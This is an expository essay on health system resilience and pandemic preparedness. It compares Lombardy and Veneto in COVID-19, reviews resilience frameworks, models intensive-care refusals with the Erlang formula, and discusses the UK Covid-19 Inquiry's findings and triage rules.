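# Health system resilience and pandemic preparedness as defences against catastrophic risk

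## Health systems, shocks and the meaning of resilience

Health system resilience is the capacity of a society's health services to absorb a sudden shock, adapt to it and change because of it while still doing their ordinary work. Pandemic preparedness is narrower and consists of the plans, stocks, staff and institutions that a government puts in place before an outbreak. Researchers and governments gave resilience serious attention after Ebola struck West Africa in 2014, and again during COVID-19. Both matter to people concerned with catastrophic risk as a second line of defence, because if prevention fails, the death toll depends partly on the state of the health system.

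Lombardy and Veneto, neighbouring regions of northern Italy, found their first COVID-19 cases on the same day, 20 February 2020. They belong to the same national health service, spent similar amounts per head, and had about three acute hospital beds per 1,000 people and populations of almost the same average age. By 1 April, the disease had killed 75 people per 100,000 in Lombardy and 10 per 100,000 in Veneto, according to Binkin, Michieletto and colleagues in *Protecting our health care workers while protecting our communities*.

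The regions differed in their public health services outside hospitals. Veneto had ten public health laboratories for 4.9 million people, while Lombardy had three for 10.1 million. Veneto's health authorities traced contacts widely, sent mobile teams to test people at home, and set aside certain hospitals for COVID-19 patients. In the first week they tested at 2.7 times Lombardy's rate. Lombardy relied on family doctors and hospitals, and admitted just over half of its known cases, compared with a quarter in Veneto. Health workers made up 14.3% of Lombardy's cases and 4.4% of Veneto's.

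This comparison has two weaknesses. Lombardy started with more cases in more places, so its hospitals were filling before contact tracing could get going, and two of the four authors worked for Veneto's prevention department. Berta, Bratti and colleagues (2021) ran a tougher test in *Administrative Border Effects in COVID-19 Related Mortality*. They compared towns on either side of Lombardy's borders, where the virus had probably spread to a similar degree, and used death rates from 2017 to 2019 to remove existing differences. In the first half of 2020, mortality among people over 80 was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the Lombardy side. They found no such gap at younger ages, and the gap among people over 80 had closed by the second half of the year. Most of it came from one decision by Lombardy's government, to house COVID-19 patients in care homes to relieve the hospitals. Some of the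 contrast between the regions therefore looks real, but a single bad choice under pressure may explain more of it than the general design of the two health systems.

### The basic terms

A health system consists of the people, facilities, supplies, money, information and institutions that prevent and treat illness. *Health System Resilience* (Fridell, Edwin and colleagues, 2019) explains that the World Health Organization (WHO) includes everything that exists mainly to promote or restore health. This definition covers contact tracers as well as surgeons.

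A shock is an event that suddenly raises the need for care, cuts the capacity to give it, or both. A pandemic does both, since it also infects the staff. Witter, Thomas and colleagues (2023) sort the troubles of health systems by how long they last and how predictable they are:

- short shocks, such as a train crash or a cyberattack
- long shocks, such as a pandemic
- short shocks that recur, such as hurricanes
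- chronic stressors, such as an ageing population
- lasting dysfunction in poor and unstable countries, where chronic problems and sudden shocks pile up together

The way a health system can cope with a shock depends on how long the shock lasts. Staff can get through a short one, such as a train crash, with effort and good planning. In a long shock, staff can't sustain the same effort and improvisation, morale falls, and the system eventually has to change how it works.

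Preparedness and resilience overlap, and *Concept analysis of health system resilience* (Al Asfoor, Tabche and colleagues, 2024) found that some researchers use one as a stand-in for the other. The difference is easiest to see in a country that has a good plan but nobody to carry it out. A stockpile is a form of preparedness, while resilience includes having nurses who turn up for dangerous work and patients who trust them enough to come in early. No ministry can create that willingness and trust in the week an outbreak starts.

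### Measuring an outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. At an R of 2, 100 infected people infect 200, who infect 400. At an R of 0.8, they infect 80, who infect 64, and the outbreak fades. R is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the epidemic. If 100,000 people are infected, an R of 1 still means another 100,000 infections. For this reason, Britain's Epidemiology Modelling Review Group, in its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021), advised reading R alongside the number of people infected.

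R also does not measure how fast an epidemic grows. A common measure of this is the doubling time, which is how long the number of infections takes to double. If a count grows from N₁ to N₂ over t days at a steady rate, the doubling time is t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂/N₁). Binkin and colleagues report that Lombardy's known cases rose from 166 to 1,077 in the seven days to 2 March 2020, which gives a doubling time of about 2.6 days. Veneto's rose from 32 to 271, which gives about 2.3 days. Veneto's epidemic therefore appears to have grown faster, but this is probably an artefact of its much more intensive testing, which finds more cases. In the first weeks of an outbreak, doubling times depend on how intensively a region tests as well as on how fast the infection spreads.

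An outbreak's doubling time depends on the reproduction number, R, and on the time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. If that interval is g days, the doubling time is roughly g × ln 2 ÷ ln R. With an interval of five days, cases double every five days if R is 2 and in just over three days if R is 3.

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the infection. WHO's first official estimate for COVID-19, which Health Policy Watch reported in *Less than 1% of all infected individuals may die from COVID-19*, was 0.6 to 1%, or 6,000 to 10,000 deaths per million infections. WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) distinguishes this rate from the case fatality ratio, which divides deaths by confirmed cases only. If a million people catch a disease, 8,000 die, and laboratories confirm 200,000 of the infections, including all the fatal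 ones, the infection fatality rate is 0.8% and the case fatality ratio is 4%. On 1 April 2020, the ratio of deaths to known cases was 17% in Lombardy and 5% in Veneto. Much of that difference probably reflects how many mild cases each region found. The fatality rate also climbs steeply in older people, according to the WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove, quoted in Science Feedback's *COVID-19 is more deadly and more contagious than seasonal flu*.

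Excess mortality avoids the testing problem. It is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, so it includes people who died without being tested and people who died of something else because they could not get care. According to *Critical Issues of Working during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, deaths from February to May 2020 were 118.8% above the expected number in Lombardy and 19.4% above it in Veneto. *The First 110,593 COVID-19 Patients Hospitalised in Lombardy* gives an estimate of 25,782 excess deaths in Lombardy between mid-February and mid-May. From October to December 2020, Veneto's excess mortality was 44.4%, more than double its spring figure.

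The table compares COVID-19 with other diseases. The fatality range for COVID-19 is the WHO estimate above. The other figures for known diseases are conventional round values, useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude. The last column shows whether each figure is a share of known cases or of all infections, because a share of known cases is higher.

| Disease | R early in an outbreak | Share who die | Share of whom |
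|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | about 1.3 | 0.1% or less | infected people |
| COVID-19 in 2020 | 2 to 3 | 0.6 to 1% (Health Policy Watch) | infected people |
| Influenza of 1918 | about 2 | 2 to 3%, far more in some places | people who fell ill |
| Ebola | 1.5 to 2 | about 50%, from 25 to 90% by outbreak | known cases |
| Hypothetical extreme pandemic | above COVID-19's | far above COVID-19's | a planning assumption |

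An extreme pandemic is one both far deadlier and more transmissible than COVID-19. None of the diseases in the table combines Ebola's fatality with the spread of COVID-19. In a country of 10 million where half the people catch a disease, a fatality rate of 0.8% means 40,000 deaths, and a rate of 30% means 1.5 million. Those 1.5 million would include a large part of the workforce that any response depends on.

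Global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a biological event so severe that governments and societies cannot contain the damage. The cause may be natural, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Whether an event meets this definition depends on the capacity to respond as well as on the pathogen, so the more resilient a health system is, the more severe a disease must be to count as a global catastrophe.

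### Five characteristics and three capacities

The best-known account of resilience came out of the Ebola epidemic. *What is a resilient health system?* (Kruk, Myers and colleagues, 2015) defines resilience as the capacity of health workers, institutions and populations to prepare for and respond to crises, keep core functions going, and reorganise afterwards if the lessons require it. It proposes that resilient systems have five characteristics.

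A resilient system is *aware*, with managers who have a current map of staff, equipment and weak points, and surveillance that detects threats in real time. It is *diverse*, able to treat a wide range of problems, so that a patient's strange symptoms are investigated rather than dismissed. It is *self-regulating*, able to isolate a threat, continue ordinary care and bring spare capacity into use quickly. It is *integrated*, with one focal point coordinating hospitals, public health agencies, other ministries, private providers and communities. It is also *adaptive*, working better after a crisis than it did before.

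Veneto fits several of these descriptions. Its laboratories gave it awareness, its separate COVID-19 hospitals were a form of self-regulation, and its hospitals and prevention services were integrated, mostly under one local management. The categories therefore describe recognisable features of a health system, but this doesn't show that those features improve survival, because it is easy to find strengths in a system that has just done well. The list also didn't come from comparing death rates. *Practical strategies to achieve resilient health systems* points out that the same five terms appear as pillars of community resilience in a 2014 book by Judith Rodin, then president of the Rockefeller Foundation. Kruk and colleagues said that the framework needed testing.

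For planning, the same paper's distinction between slow and fast variables is more useful. A government can add fast variables, such as isolation units and quarantine, during an emergency, but slow ones, such as trained staff, buildings and public trust, take longer to build. Liberia had fewer than 100 doctors for about 3.5 million people when Ebola arrived, and no emergency budget could fix that shortage within months. Investing in slow variables also improves routine care in ordinary years, a benefit the paper, following Rodin, calls the resilience dividend.

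Kruk and colleagues treat law as a precondition for all of this, especially the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states detect, report and respond to international health emergencies. Under the IHR, each of the 196 member states must build and maintain core capacities for surveillance and response, including at ports and airports, and keep a national focal point that WHO can reach at any hour. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. It must also avoid restricting travel and trade more than the health risk warrants. In 2024, governments adopted amendments that added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The regulations carry no penalties, so a state that fails to build the capacities or reports late risks little more than embarrassment.

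*Governance and Capacity to Manage Resilience of Health Systems* (Blanchet, Nam and colleagues, 2017) draws on ecology and distinguishes three capacities by how much a system has to change. *Absorptive* capacity is the ability to deliver the same quantity and quality of care, as fairly as before, with the same resources. *Adaptive* capacity is the ability to deliver the same care with fewer or different resources. *Transformative* capacity is the ability to change the system's structure and functions when the old ones no longer suit the conditions.

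Cases in *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Kruk, Ling and colleagues, 2017) illustrate the difference between adaptation and transformation. War in Syria raised Lebanon's population by about 30%. The government and its partners adapted by opening 20 public health centres and supporting 100 private ones, which expanded primary care by 40%. The adaptation was incomplete, since about a quarter of refugees needed hospital or specialist care and 23% of those could not get it, mostly because of fees. Indonesia comes closer to transformation. After the 2004 tsunami, officials in Aceh needed two weeks to set up a coordination centre. When an earthquake hit Yogyakarta in 2006, medical teams mobilised quickly, and in 2009 the country established nine permanent regional crisis centres. Yogyakarta was an easier test, though, because Aceh had lost more than half of its health workers to death or displacement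 and had recently seen armed conflict.

What lets a system absorb, adapt or transform, in Blanchet and colleagues' account, is governance, which they divide into four capacities:

- **Knowledge:** combining information from many sources, including sources outside the health sector.
- **Uncertainty:** anticipating surprises and coping with them, which takes money that managers can move.
- **Interdependence:** handling the ties between health and other systems, from the local level to the international.
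- **Legitimacy:** building institutions that people accept and trust.

COVID-19 gave researchers a chance to check this scheme. Saulnier and colleagues reviewed the literature on resilience from the first two years of the pandemic, and Topp (2024), in *Factors of Power and Equity*, assesses their findings. The studies largely confirmed that the four capacities matter, but covered transformation much less than absorbing and adapting. The review also found factors missing from the framework, including fairness, the values behind decisions, the governance of private providers, and whether health workers regard those in charge as legitimate. Care-home and community staff, for instance, often had no part in decisions and had to adapt alone, and they became less willing to cooperate.

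"Largely confirmed" deserves some caution. Sorting articles under four headings can show that the headings are broad enough to fit the articles, but not that countries with more of the four capacities had fewer deaths.

### The dispute over the concept

Health system resilience has no agreed definition. Fridell and colleagues found eleven different descriptions in 24 publications. A later review, *Health System Performance and Resilience in Times of Crisis*, counted 13 frameworks, and Al Asfoor and colleagues, who examined 130 studies, found none that everyone accepts. Blanchet and colleagues define absorbing a shock as coping with the same resources, whereas Fridell and colleagues, summarising the wider literature, describe it as the ability to use additional ones. As a result, surge capacity, the extra patients a system can treat at short notice by adding or reassigning staff, supplies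 and space, counts as absorption under one definition and adaptation under the other.

Witter and colleagues answer that the definitions share a core. Most specify a kind of shock or strain and what counts as coping with it, usually keeping essential services running, and some add a mechanism. That seems fair, but this shared core is only enough to discuss resilience, not to score it. They advise against treating resilience as an outcome to measure, partly because existing indices of capacity poorly predicted how countries would fare in COVID-19. They would rather track what services deliver before, during and after a shock.

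A deeper objection concerns power. The concept came from the study of ecosystems, which have no governments deciding what to fund. Witter and colleagues give the example of a clinic that never runs out of essential medicines. The cause may be a sound supply chain with some slack, or a nurse who borrows from neighbouring clinics and collects informal payments to buy drugs privately. An indicator of availability would not distinguish between the two. Praising the second kind of resilience lets governments avoid funding the first. The risk grows with "everyday resilience", the term that Barasa, Cloete and Gilson (2017), in *From bouncing back, to nurturing emergence*, use for the capacity to keep delivering good care under constant strain. They mean it as a strength to nurture, but a treasury could take it as evidence that the strain is tolerable.

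Defenders of the concept have replied in two ways. Kruk and colleagues (2017) accept that the danger is real but deny that it follows from the concept. They write that communities should not carry crises alone, and that success should be judged by fair gains in health, not by the security of rich countries. Topp argues that resilience is a capacity and does not guarantee fairness. Hospitals that made room for COVID-19 patients by cutting other services were resilient in this sense, even though other patients suffered. On this view, researchers should ask separately what a system can do, who chooses how it responds, and who benefits.

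Topp's position is more convincing, because good intentions in a definition do not control what happens in practice. Ling, Larson and colleagues, including Kruk, found that in Liberia the functions valued by global and national bodies improved more over the Ebola epidemic than those valued by community leaders and local health workers. However, Witter and colleagues note that a crisis can free front-line staff from slow and ill-informed orders, so shifting responsibility downwards is not always a burden.

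Kruk and colleagues list three things that resilience adds to the older work of strengthening health systems: attention to how systems change under stress, methods from other fields such as logistics, and a banner under which separate global health campaigns can unite. The third is a political convenience, but the first suggests that resilience is more than a new name for that work. Witter and colleagues point out that a system can perform well in stable years and break under a shock, or hold up under a shock while giving mediocre care the rest of the time. Lombardy, with its extensive hospital network, may have been a system of the first kind.

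*On the resilience of health systems*, a study of 47 African countries, makes the most useful distinction for catastrophic risk. It separates resilience to known threats from the inherent resilience a system needs against unforeseen shocks. A government can prepare for known threats by drilling for influenza or buying smallpox vaccine. Those preparations may be useless against an engineered pathogen or a disaster that is not a disease, while trained staff, flexible funding and public trust remain useful.

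## What happens when hospitals fill up

During a wave of infection, patients arrive faster than others leave, and the beds fill. Managers postpone planned operations and open extra beds in operating theatres and ordinary wards. Each nurse watches more patients, so they notice a failing kidney or an empty syringe pump later. Doctors with one intensive care bed left become more hesitant to offer it to a frail patient. People wait for hours in emergency departments, and ambulances queue outside with patients still on board, so fewer crews are free for the next call. Some people never reach a bed. Each of these steps can lead to deaths, and most happen before the hospital is completely full.

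The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, published in March 2026, found that during the pandemic hospitals failed to admit some people they should have, ambulance patients often waited hours to get in, and some seriously ill patients never got into intensive care.

No official told British doctors to raise the threshold for intensive care, but many probably did. *Intensive care*, expert evidence to the Inquiry by the intensive care doctors Summers and Suntharalingam (2024), describes an analysis of 142,540 patients, most of them British, who were in hospital with COVID-19 between March and December 2020. Patients were less likely to be in intensive care during surges than between them, and the difference was larger for older people. Death rates on ordinary wards were highest when older patients had the least chance of an intensive care bed. Some of those who died might have survived in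 intensive care, though the data cannot prove it.

### Why refusals rise faster than demand

An intensive care unit can turn people away even when it has empty beds on most days, because patients arrive in bunches. The Erlang loss formula, which the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges, gives the share of arrivals who find every bed taken:

share refused = (Aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + Aᶜ ÷ c!)

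Here c is the number of beds, and c! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to c. A is the load, which is arrivals per day multiplied by the average stay in days. It equals the average number of beds patients would fill if the unit never refused anyone. Each term on the bottom of the fraction is the relative likelihood that a given number of beds are full, from none to all c. The top is the term for all c, so the fraction is the share of time the unit is full.

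In a hypothetical intensive care unit with 20 beds and an average stay of 8 days, 2 arrivals a day create demand for an average of 16 beds, and the unit refuses about 6% of patients, or 4 a month. At 3 arrivals a day, demand averages 24 beds and the unit refuses about 26%, or 23 a month. A 50% rise in demand therefore increases refusals about sixfold. If going without intensive care raised a patient's risk of death by 30 percentage points, refusals would cause about one death a month in the first case and seven in the second. Average occupancy, the figure managers usually watch, would rise only from 75% to 89%.

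Longer stays fill a unit just as extra arrivals do. If patients still come at 2 a day but stay 12 days instead of 8, the load is again 24 and the unit again turns away 26% of patients. For COVID-19, international guidelines suggested that doctors needed at least 10 to 12 days of intensive care to judge whether a patient would recover.

The formula assumes that patients arrive at random around a steady average, that a refused patient leaves and doesn't come back, and that every bed always has its staff. Epidemics break all three assumptions. Arrivals grow from day to day, refused patients wait on a ward and get sicker, and nurses fall ill. Real units also have options that the formula omits, such as moving patients elsewhere or squeezing in another bed. The 26% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital, but refusals do rise steeply as a unit nears full capacity.

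### Staff, supplies, space and coordination

Surge capacity has four parts, and a hospital can treat only as many extra patients as the scarcest of them allows.

Space is usually easier to find than staff or equipment. In spring 2020 the British government set up the Nightingale hospitals, emergency facilities meant to add large numbers of beds. According to Summers and Suntharalingam, these proved impossible to staff and equip at scale and were unsuitable for patients with several failing organs. Existing hospitals put their extra patients in improvised units instead.

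Supplies are harder to increase, but money can often solve the problem. In February 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) in England could find 7,357 ventilators, including those for children and those in ambulances, while government modelling suggested it might need as many as 59,000. Two purchasing programmes eventually secured 26,000 devices for £569 million. By then the estimated need had fallen, partly because the models now allowed for restrictions on social contact. A shortage of oxygen was less expected, but some English hospitals nearly ran out and had to ration it and divert patients.

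Trained staff usually run out first, because an intensive care nurse takes years to train. A patient on a ventilator normally has one such nurse at all times. National guidance in 2020 allowed as few as one specialist nurse for every six ventilated patients, and the Inquiry found that nurses could be responsible for up to four. One nurse told the Inquiry that "you're putting out fires, rather than caring for the patient".

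| Role in intensive care | Patients per staff member, January 2020 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Physiotherapist | 4 | 8 to 15 |
| Junior doctor | 8 | 12 to 23 |
| Pharmacist | 10 | 13 to 26 |
| Consultant | 12 | 16 to 33 |

Hospitals filled some of the gaps with staff from elsewhere. Anaesthetists were especially useful because they already knew how to manage ventilators, but moving them delayed the return of planned surgery and affected heart and maternity care, according to the Inquiry's report, as quoted in the Association of Anaesthetists' *Covid-19 Inquiry*.

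A pandemic also makes hospital staff ill. If the number of patients doubles while a tenth of the nurses are off sick, each remaining nurse has 2.2 times the usual load. Infected staff can also pass the virus to patients and colleagues, which is one reason the high share of health workers among Lombardy's early cases was so worrying. In Britain, illness, self-isolation and shielding (the official advice to stay at home for people at high risk) took staff away from hospitals that already had too few. Many health workers died, a disproportionate number of them from ethnic minorities. Britain's records of these deaths were so poor that Hallett asked all four of its governments to set up a system for recording them.

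Exhaustion and distress were much more common among staff than death. A survey of intensive care staff in 56 English hospitals, with 6,080 responses over three rounds, found that almost two-thirds met the screening threshold for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or harmful drinking at the height of the second wave. About 41% reported severe difficulty with day-to-day functioning. Screening questionnaires find more cases than a psychiatrist would diagnose, and the survey had no figures from before the pandemic. Still, tired and distressed people make more mistakes, and some of them leave, so fewer staff are available for the next wave.

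Coordination means moving patients and staff to where there is room, and it works best when the wave hits some places harder than others. If five of the 20-bed units described above, each with 2 arrivals a day, shared all their beds perfectly, they would refuse fewer than 1 patient in 200, compared with 1 in 16 when each unit works alone. If all five had 3 arrivals a day, they would have enough patients to fill 120 beds but only 100 beds, so they would refuse at least a sixth of patients however well they cooperated.

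Hospitals in England transferred 68 critically ill patients to other hospitals for lack of room between December 2019 and February 2020, and 2,152 in the same months a year later. It is still unclear whether these transfers harmed patients. A study of 108 patients in one Scottish unit found no significant difference in deaths between those moved for lack of room and the others. A much larger Swedish study, from before the pandemic, found that patients moved for lack of room had 25% higher odds of dying within 30 days than patients being sent back to their home hospital. That comparison is hard to interpret because patients returning to their home hospital are often past the worst of their illness.

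### How much time extra beds buy

Suppose the number of epidemic patients in hospital grows by 20% a day. It doubles every 3.8 days (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2), so doubling the beds open to those patients delays the point at which hospitals fill up by 3.8 days. The next doubling takes twice as many new beds and adds another 3.8 days. Slowing the spread is far more effective. At 5% growth a day, the first doubling of beds delays that point by 14 days.

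The rule applies only to beds open to epidemic patients, so a system that starts nearly full gains more time from new beds than the increase in its total suggests. On 30 January 2020, England's acute hospitals had 3,654 intensive care beds, of which 83.3% were occupied and about 610 were free. By 23 January 2021, the hospitals had expanded to 6,305 beds. If ordinary patients had still needed as many beds as before, about 3,260 would have been free for COVID-19 patients, more than five times as many. At 20% growth a day, that increase would delay the point at which the beds fill by about nine days.

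Nine days is useful if something else is about to slow the epidemic. If hospitals have 1,000 beds and the number of patients needing one will peak at 1,200, another 200 beds cover everyone, but if that number is still growing by 20% a day, the extra beds would fill in one day. Summers and Suntharalingam, who worked in intensive care through the pandemic, thought the NHS would have failed "if the pandemic had doubled for even one more week".

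### Death rates in strained hospitals

The best estimates of how many people died because hospitals were too full come from the United States. *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals* (Kadri, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. It calculates a monthly surge index for each hospital: the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by how ill they were, relative to the hospital's pre-pandemic beds. It then compares death rates after adjusting for patients' individual risks.

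Death rates rose steadily with the index. Compared with the less busy half of all hospital-months, the odds of death were 11% higher between the 50th and 75th percentiles, 42% higher between the 90th and 95th, and twice as high in the busiest 1%. Doubling the odds would raise a patient's risk of dying from 15% to 26%, for example. If strain caused the whole difference, it accounted for 5,868 deaths, or 23.2% of the total, with a plausible range from 3,584 to 8,171.

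The effect of hospital strain on deaths was stronger from June to August than from March to May, even though more patients were getting steroids, which save lives in severe COVID-19. It appeared again a year later. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted from hospital strain* (2024) describes a study of 223,380 patients in 620 US hospitals between July and November 2021. Deaths rose with the surge index in every type of hospital, from those with a single small intensive care unit to those with heart-lung machines. An estimated 7,375 deaths, or 21.5% of the total, may have resulted from the strain, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a summary service for doctors.

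The main weakness of both studies is confounding, since patients may have been sicker for other reasons in the places and months in which hospitals were full. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates*, a study of over 7,000 patients, found that deaths rose in the winter surge and fell again in spring, but patients also seemed more ill when they arrived in winter, perhaps because they came later in the course of the disease. When hospitals send milder cases home, the patients they admit are sicker on average, so a larger share die even if care is as good as ever. In the Delta wave, places with few vaccinated people may have had both fuller hospitals and sicker patients. Hospital data also omit people who died at home because they couldn't get a bed, which creates an error in the other direction.

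Patients without COVID-19 offer a partial check, because strain should hurt them too, but the results are mixed. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* found that in Ontario and Alberta, deaths among COVID-19 patients rose with the surge index, while deaths from five other conditions didn't. Either those hospitals protected their other patients well, or much of the COVID-19 effect came from patients arriving sicker. American surgical patients fared worse. *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* found that in spring 2020, the odds of death rose 59% more for urgent surgery and 40% more for emergency surgery in hospitals with very many COVID-19 patients than in those with few. Planned surgery, which a hospital can put off until it has the staff, showed no clear difference.

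Hospitals' death rates in a pandemic also depend on much more than crowding. *Variation in COVID-19 mortality across 117 US hospitals* (2021) found 46% higher odds of death in the fifth of hospitals with the heaviest load in April 2020. But death rates at individual hospitals ranged from 0% to 44.4%, and large differences remained after adjusting for load and patients' characteristics.

Hospital strain very probably killed people, because the link between strain and deaths grows with the size of the surge and appeared in two separate waves. The estimate that strain caused one death in four or five is much less certain, and applying it to another disease or country would be unwise.

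### The British inquiry

Britain entered the pandemic with little spare hospital capacity. England had 10.5 intensive care beds per 100,000 people in 2020, compared with 16.3 in France, 25.8 in the United States and 33.9 in Germany, according to international estimates cited by the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine, a professional body. A British audit that used a narrower definition found 5.0 per 100,000 across England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Faculty put occupancy before the pandemic at 84% in Scotland, 87% in England and at least 95% in Wales and Northern Ireland. England was also short of 40,000 nurses, its former chief nursing officer told the Inquiry, according to Vibe 107.6's *Hellish scenes and body bag shortages*.

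Hallett concluded that the health services "coped, but only just". She also said, in a statement quoted by The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026), that there was "clearly overwhelm". The way England counted its beds helps to explain how both could be true. On 23 January 2021, patients filled 5,509 intensive care beds in England. That was 87% of the expanded total, the measure England reported, and 151% of the beds it had a year earlier, which is closer to the measure used in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Summers and Suntharalingam think the English measure left politicians and the public unaware of how thinly hospitals had spread their staff.

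One of the most serious errors was about how the virus spreads. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* explains that the first infection-control guidance assumed spread by contact and failed to take proper account of spread through the air. A loose surgical mask stops large droplets fairly well, but small floating particles get round its edges, and keeping them out takes a close-fitting respirator tested on the wearer's face. The guidance therefore added to the risk staff already faced from shortages of protective equipment. Hallett wants future guidance to assume every plausible route of spread until there is good evidence against it. That would mean buying more respirators than some outbreaks need, but the expense seems reasonable given how hard it is to replace staff.

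The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* sets out her ten recommendations:

- a standing arrangement for writing infection-control guidance, with experts on how viruses spread
- published rules on hospital visits, as light as possible
- more people qualified to test the fit of respirators
- health records that can quickly identify the people at highest risk
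- plans for surge capacity in urgent and emergency care
- plans to expand hospital capacity fast, covering staff, training, equipment, power and oxygen
- a UK-wide framework for allocating intensive care if it runs out
- systematic data on health workers' deaths
- one standard way to record patients' wishes about treatment, including resuscitation
- support for health workers from the start of a pandemic

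The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, describes how ministers considered each recommendation and what they will do next. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) tracks the government's progress on a public dashboard. Outsiders will be able to check some of this themselves, because Hallett asked for published surge plans, a review every three years and tests of the hospital plans in pandemic exercises.

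The Association of Anaesthetists and two allied bodies argue that without more staff now, any plan will leave Britain no better prepared than it was in 2020. They represent the people the government would have to hire, so they have an interest in saying this, but the evidence on staffing supports them. Planners can choose which ward will become an intensive care unit, but its nurses need to have been trained years before.

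### The cost of keeping beds empty

Health ministries have good reasons to avoid empty beds. The 20-bed unit would need about 28 beds to bring refusals at 3 arrivals a day back down to roughly 6%. In an ordinary year, with 2 arrivals a day, the 28 beds would be only 57% full. The ministry would be paying for eight more beds and the nurses to staff them with money that could otherwise go to vaccination or cancer care.

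Even without a pandemic, a unit that runs close to full may have to refuse patients. At 2.5 arrivals a day, the 20-bed unit would be 84% full on average, about the same as England's intensive care in January 2020, and would refuse 16% of patients according to the formula. Real units avoid most of those refusals by postponing operations, discharging people early and moving patients elsewhere. If they already do this every winter, they have less scope to do more in an emergency. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine warned in 2026 that the existing crisis in emergency care weakens Britain's ability to withstand another pandemic (NEN, *Emergency Care crisis threatens UK’s ability to withstand next pandemic, RCEM warns*).

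The best compromise is probably capacity that is also useful in normal times. Ward nurses can train in intensive care and keep their skills up with regular shifts there. Builders can install enough oxygen pipes and power for a ward to take ventilators later. These measures cost much less than empty staffed beds, and they help with a bad winter, a large accident or an unfamiliar disease. But neither these measures nor any number of beds a country would realistically pay for could keep up with an epidemic that doubles every four days. The number of beds also doesn't explain the gap between Lombardy and Veneto, which had about the same number per person.

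### Choosing who gets the last bed

If intensive care runs out, somebody has to decide who gets it. Triage rules for this situation usually try to save as many lives as possible, but that aim is ambiguous. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with intensive care and 60% without it, while another has a 50% chance with it and 5% without. A rule based on the chance of survival gives the bed to the first patient, while one based on benefit gives it to the second, whose chances improve by 45 percentage points instead of 20. The rule based on benefit saves more lives on average, but doctors facing a new disease may not know these numbers.

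Britain came close to adopting such rules. On 21 March 2020 the health department asked three experts, including Suntharalingam, to draft a scheme. Under their proposal, doctors would decide as usual while any intensive care bed in the country was free. They would rank patients only in a declared national emergency, according to how likely each was to survive and benefit. The scheme tracked how close hospitals were to that point using CRITCON, a scale from 0 to 4 on which doctors report the strain on their own unit. A week later officials told the group that they no longer expected beds to run out and would issue no guidance. The Intensive Care Society published a version in April, but several medical bodies declined to endorse it.

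Disabled people had strong reasons to object to such rules. In the same week, Britain's official guideline body issued an algorithm that took account of frailty. A frailty score measures how much help a person needs in daily life, so a healthy young adult with a learning disability could be rated as frail. The body amended the text within 48 hours, after representatives of people with learning disabilities threatened legal action. The drafting group also dropped its numerical scores and changed how it assessed frailty. Even without a bad measure, a rule that saves the most lives may still turn away more people from groups that already have worse health, because illness and disability can lower a person's real chances of survival.

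Others fear that doctors would start to use published rules too early, while there are still beds. Summers and Suntharalingam counter that without rules, frightened and exhausted staff make the same choices alone, inconsistently and with nobody checking. Suntharalingam helped to write the scheme he was defending, but the signs that doctors quietly raised the threshold during surges support the argument. Some disability advocates agreed, and unsuccessfully challenged in court the government's decision to publish nothing. The public may also be more ready for the discussion than officials assumed. In a survey of 763 people in summer 2020, respondents broadly supported saving the most lives when doctors can't save everyone. Hallett supported publication and asked for a framework with clear triggers, wide public consultation and legal clarity for doctors.

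The hardest question is whether doctors may take a patient off a ventilator to give it to someone with a better chance of survival, and the British draft did not address it. In a very large pandemic, the answer might matter more than any ranking of new arrivals. If a full unit has 20 beds and patients stay 8 days, only 2.5 beds come free each day. If 25 new patients a day need a bed, the unit turns away nine in ten of them, while patients who fell ill earlier keep their beds whatever their chances.

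## The patients who lose their ordinary care

People who never catch the disease also die in an epidemic because they lose the care they would have had in a normal year. Epidemiologists call these indirect deaths.

During an epidemic, patients lose ordinary care for several reasons at once. Clinics close because staff have died or won't work without protection. Managers move the remaining nurses to the epidemic response. Curfews and closed roads keep patients from travelling. Other patients could get care but stay home for fear of catching the disease in the waiting room, which is a reasonable fear in a clinic without gloves or isolation rooms. The harm depends on the illness. Most people can safely miss one blood pressure check, but severe malaria kills 45 to 80% of patients without treatment and 5 to 20% with it, according to *Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from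 Malaria* (Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues, 2016).

### Why indirect deaths are hard to count

Excess mortality combines direct and indirect deaths, minus any deaths the epidemic prevented. Suppose a region expects 10,000 deaths in a year and records 12,000, of which doctors attribute 1,300 to the epidemic disease. The other 700 excess deaths are a mix of untested cases and indirect deaths, and the total doesn't show how many are in each group. If quiet roads and a mild influenza season also prevented 300 deaths, there are 1,000 deaths to explain. Some deaths are both direct and indirect, such as that of an infected patient who waits too long for an ambulance. Indirect deaths can also come too late to be noticed, as when a cancer that doctors find six months late kills the patient four years later.

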